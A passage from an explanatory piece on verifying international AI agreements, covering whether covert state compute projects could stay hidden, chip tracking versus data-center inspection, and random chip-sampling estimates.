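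The 1.5 million figure also leaves out the chance of finding the project later. The authors think outsiders would very likely detect a project of that size eventually, though they are less sure of this than of their other conclusions. They expect better tools by 2040, such as reliable lie detectors and ways to audit AI systems without exposing secrets. AI Futures Project wants to speed up work on lie detectors if it is done openly, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

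AI Futures Project says that its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain. It is unclear whether developers can prevent the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A hidden project that stole a leading model could skip much of the training. It is also unclear how much a shortage of computing slows research. AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenfold cut in computing makes the most rapid phase of AI progress six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. If the true figure is near the bottom of that range, a small hidden share of computing is considerably more dangerous.

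### The dispute over whether a large site can stay hidden

Epoch AI holds that large build-outs are hard to keep secret. This is consistent with its experience of measuring dozens of them from space, but the owners mostly built those in the open. Dylan Patel thinks China could put the world's largest AI data center inside a smelter without outsiders noticing. Koopmanschap and Barten take a middle position, that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult but possible.

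*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends watching both chips and buildings but expects chips to be the more reliable target, mainly because a state could split a project among small sites. Some AI chips need distinctive liquid cooling, but others can be cooled by air, and the paper expects that a state could hide the difference. It adds that inspectors who visited every medium-sized data center would mostly see buildings without AI chips, some of them full of classified government computers. Fewer than 20 factories are needed to make AI chips, so inspectors would have far fewer places to watch. For domestic regulation, where owners are less determined to cheat, the paper says monitoring data centers may be enough.

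Baker and colleagues propose combining six largely independent layers of verification: security features on the chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. They treat satellite images and inspections of suspect sites as supplements, because a determined state could evade them. But evasion may expose the state in another way. A state that built underwater to avoid satellites, for example, might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such work, whose staff could reveal the project. The layers that rely on people could start soon, while the technical ones still need years of development.

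They also suggest checking the location and owner of a random sample of chips, from the factory until their destruction. Fairly small samples would be enough. If 1% of registered chips had gone missing, checking 300 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. If only 0.1% had gone missing, the bottom of AI Futures Project's range, the same chance would require checking about 3,000. A gap would prove that someone had diverted chips and show who was responsible for them, but not where they had gone.

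Much of the disagreement is about sites of different sizes. Epoch AI is considering new campuses of hundreds of megawatts, while the argument for tracking chips concerns sites under 10 MW, so both could be right. The harder dispute is over whether a single large site could be hidden by a good disguise, such as Patel's smelter, and nobody has published a test of that.

The choice between tracking chips and searching for buildings also depends on when the chips were made. Tracking chips from the factory doesn't help find those that disappeared before the tracking began, and AI Futures Project expects a Chinese diversion to happen before then. For those chips, inspectors would have to rely on old sales records, human sources and a search for the buildings.
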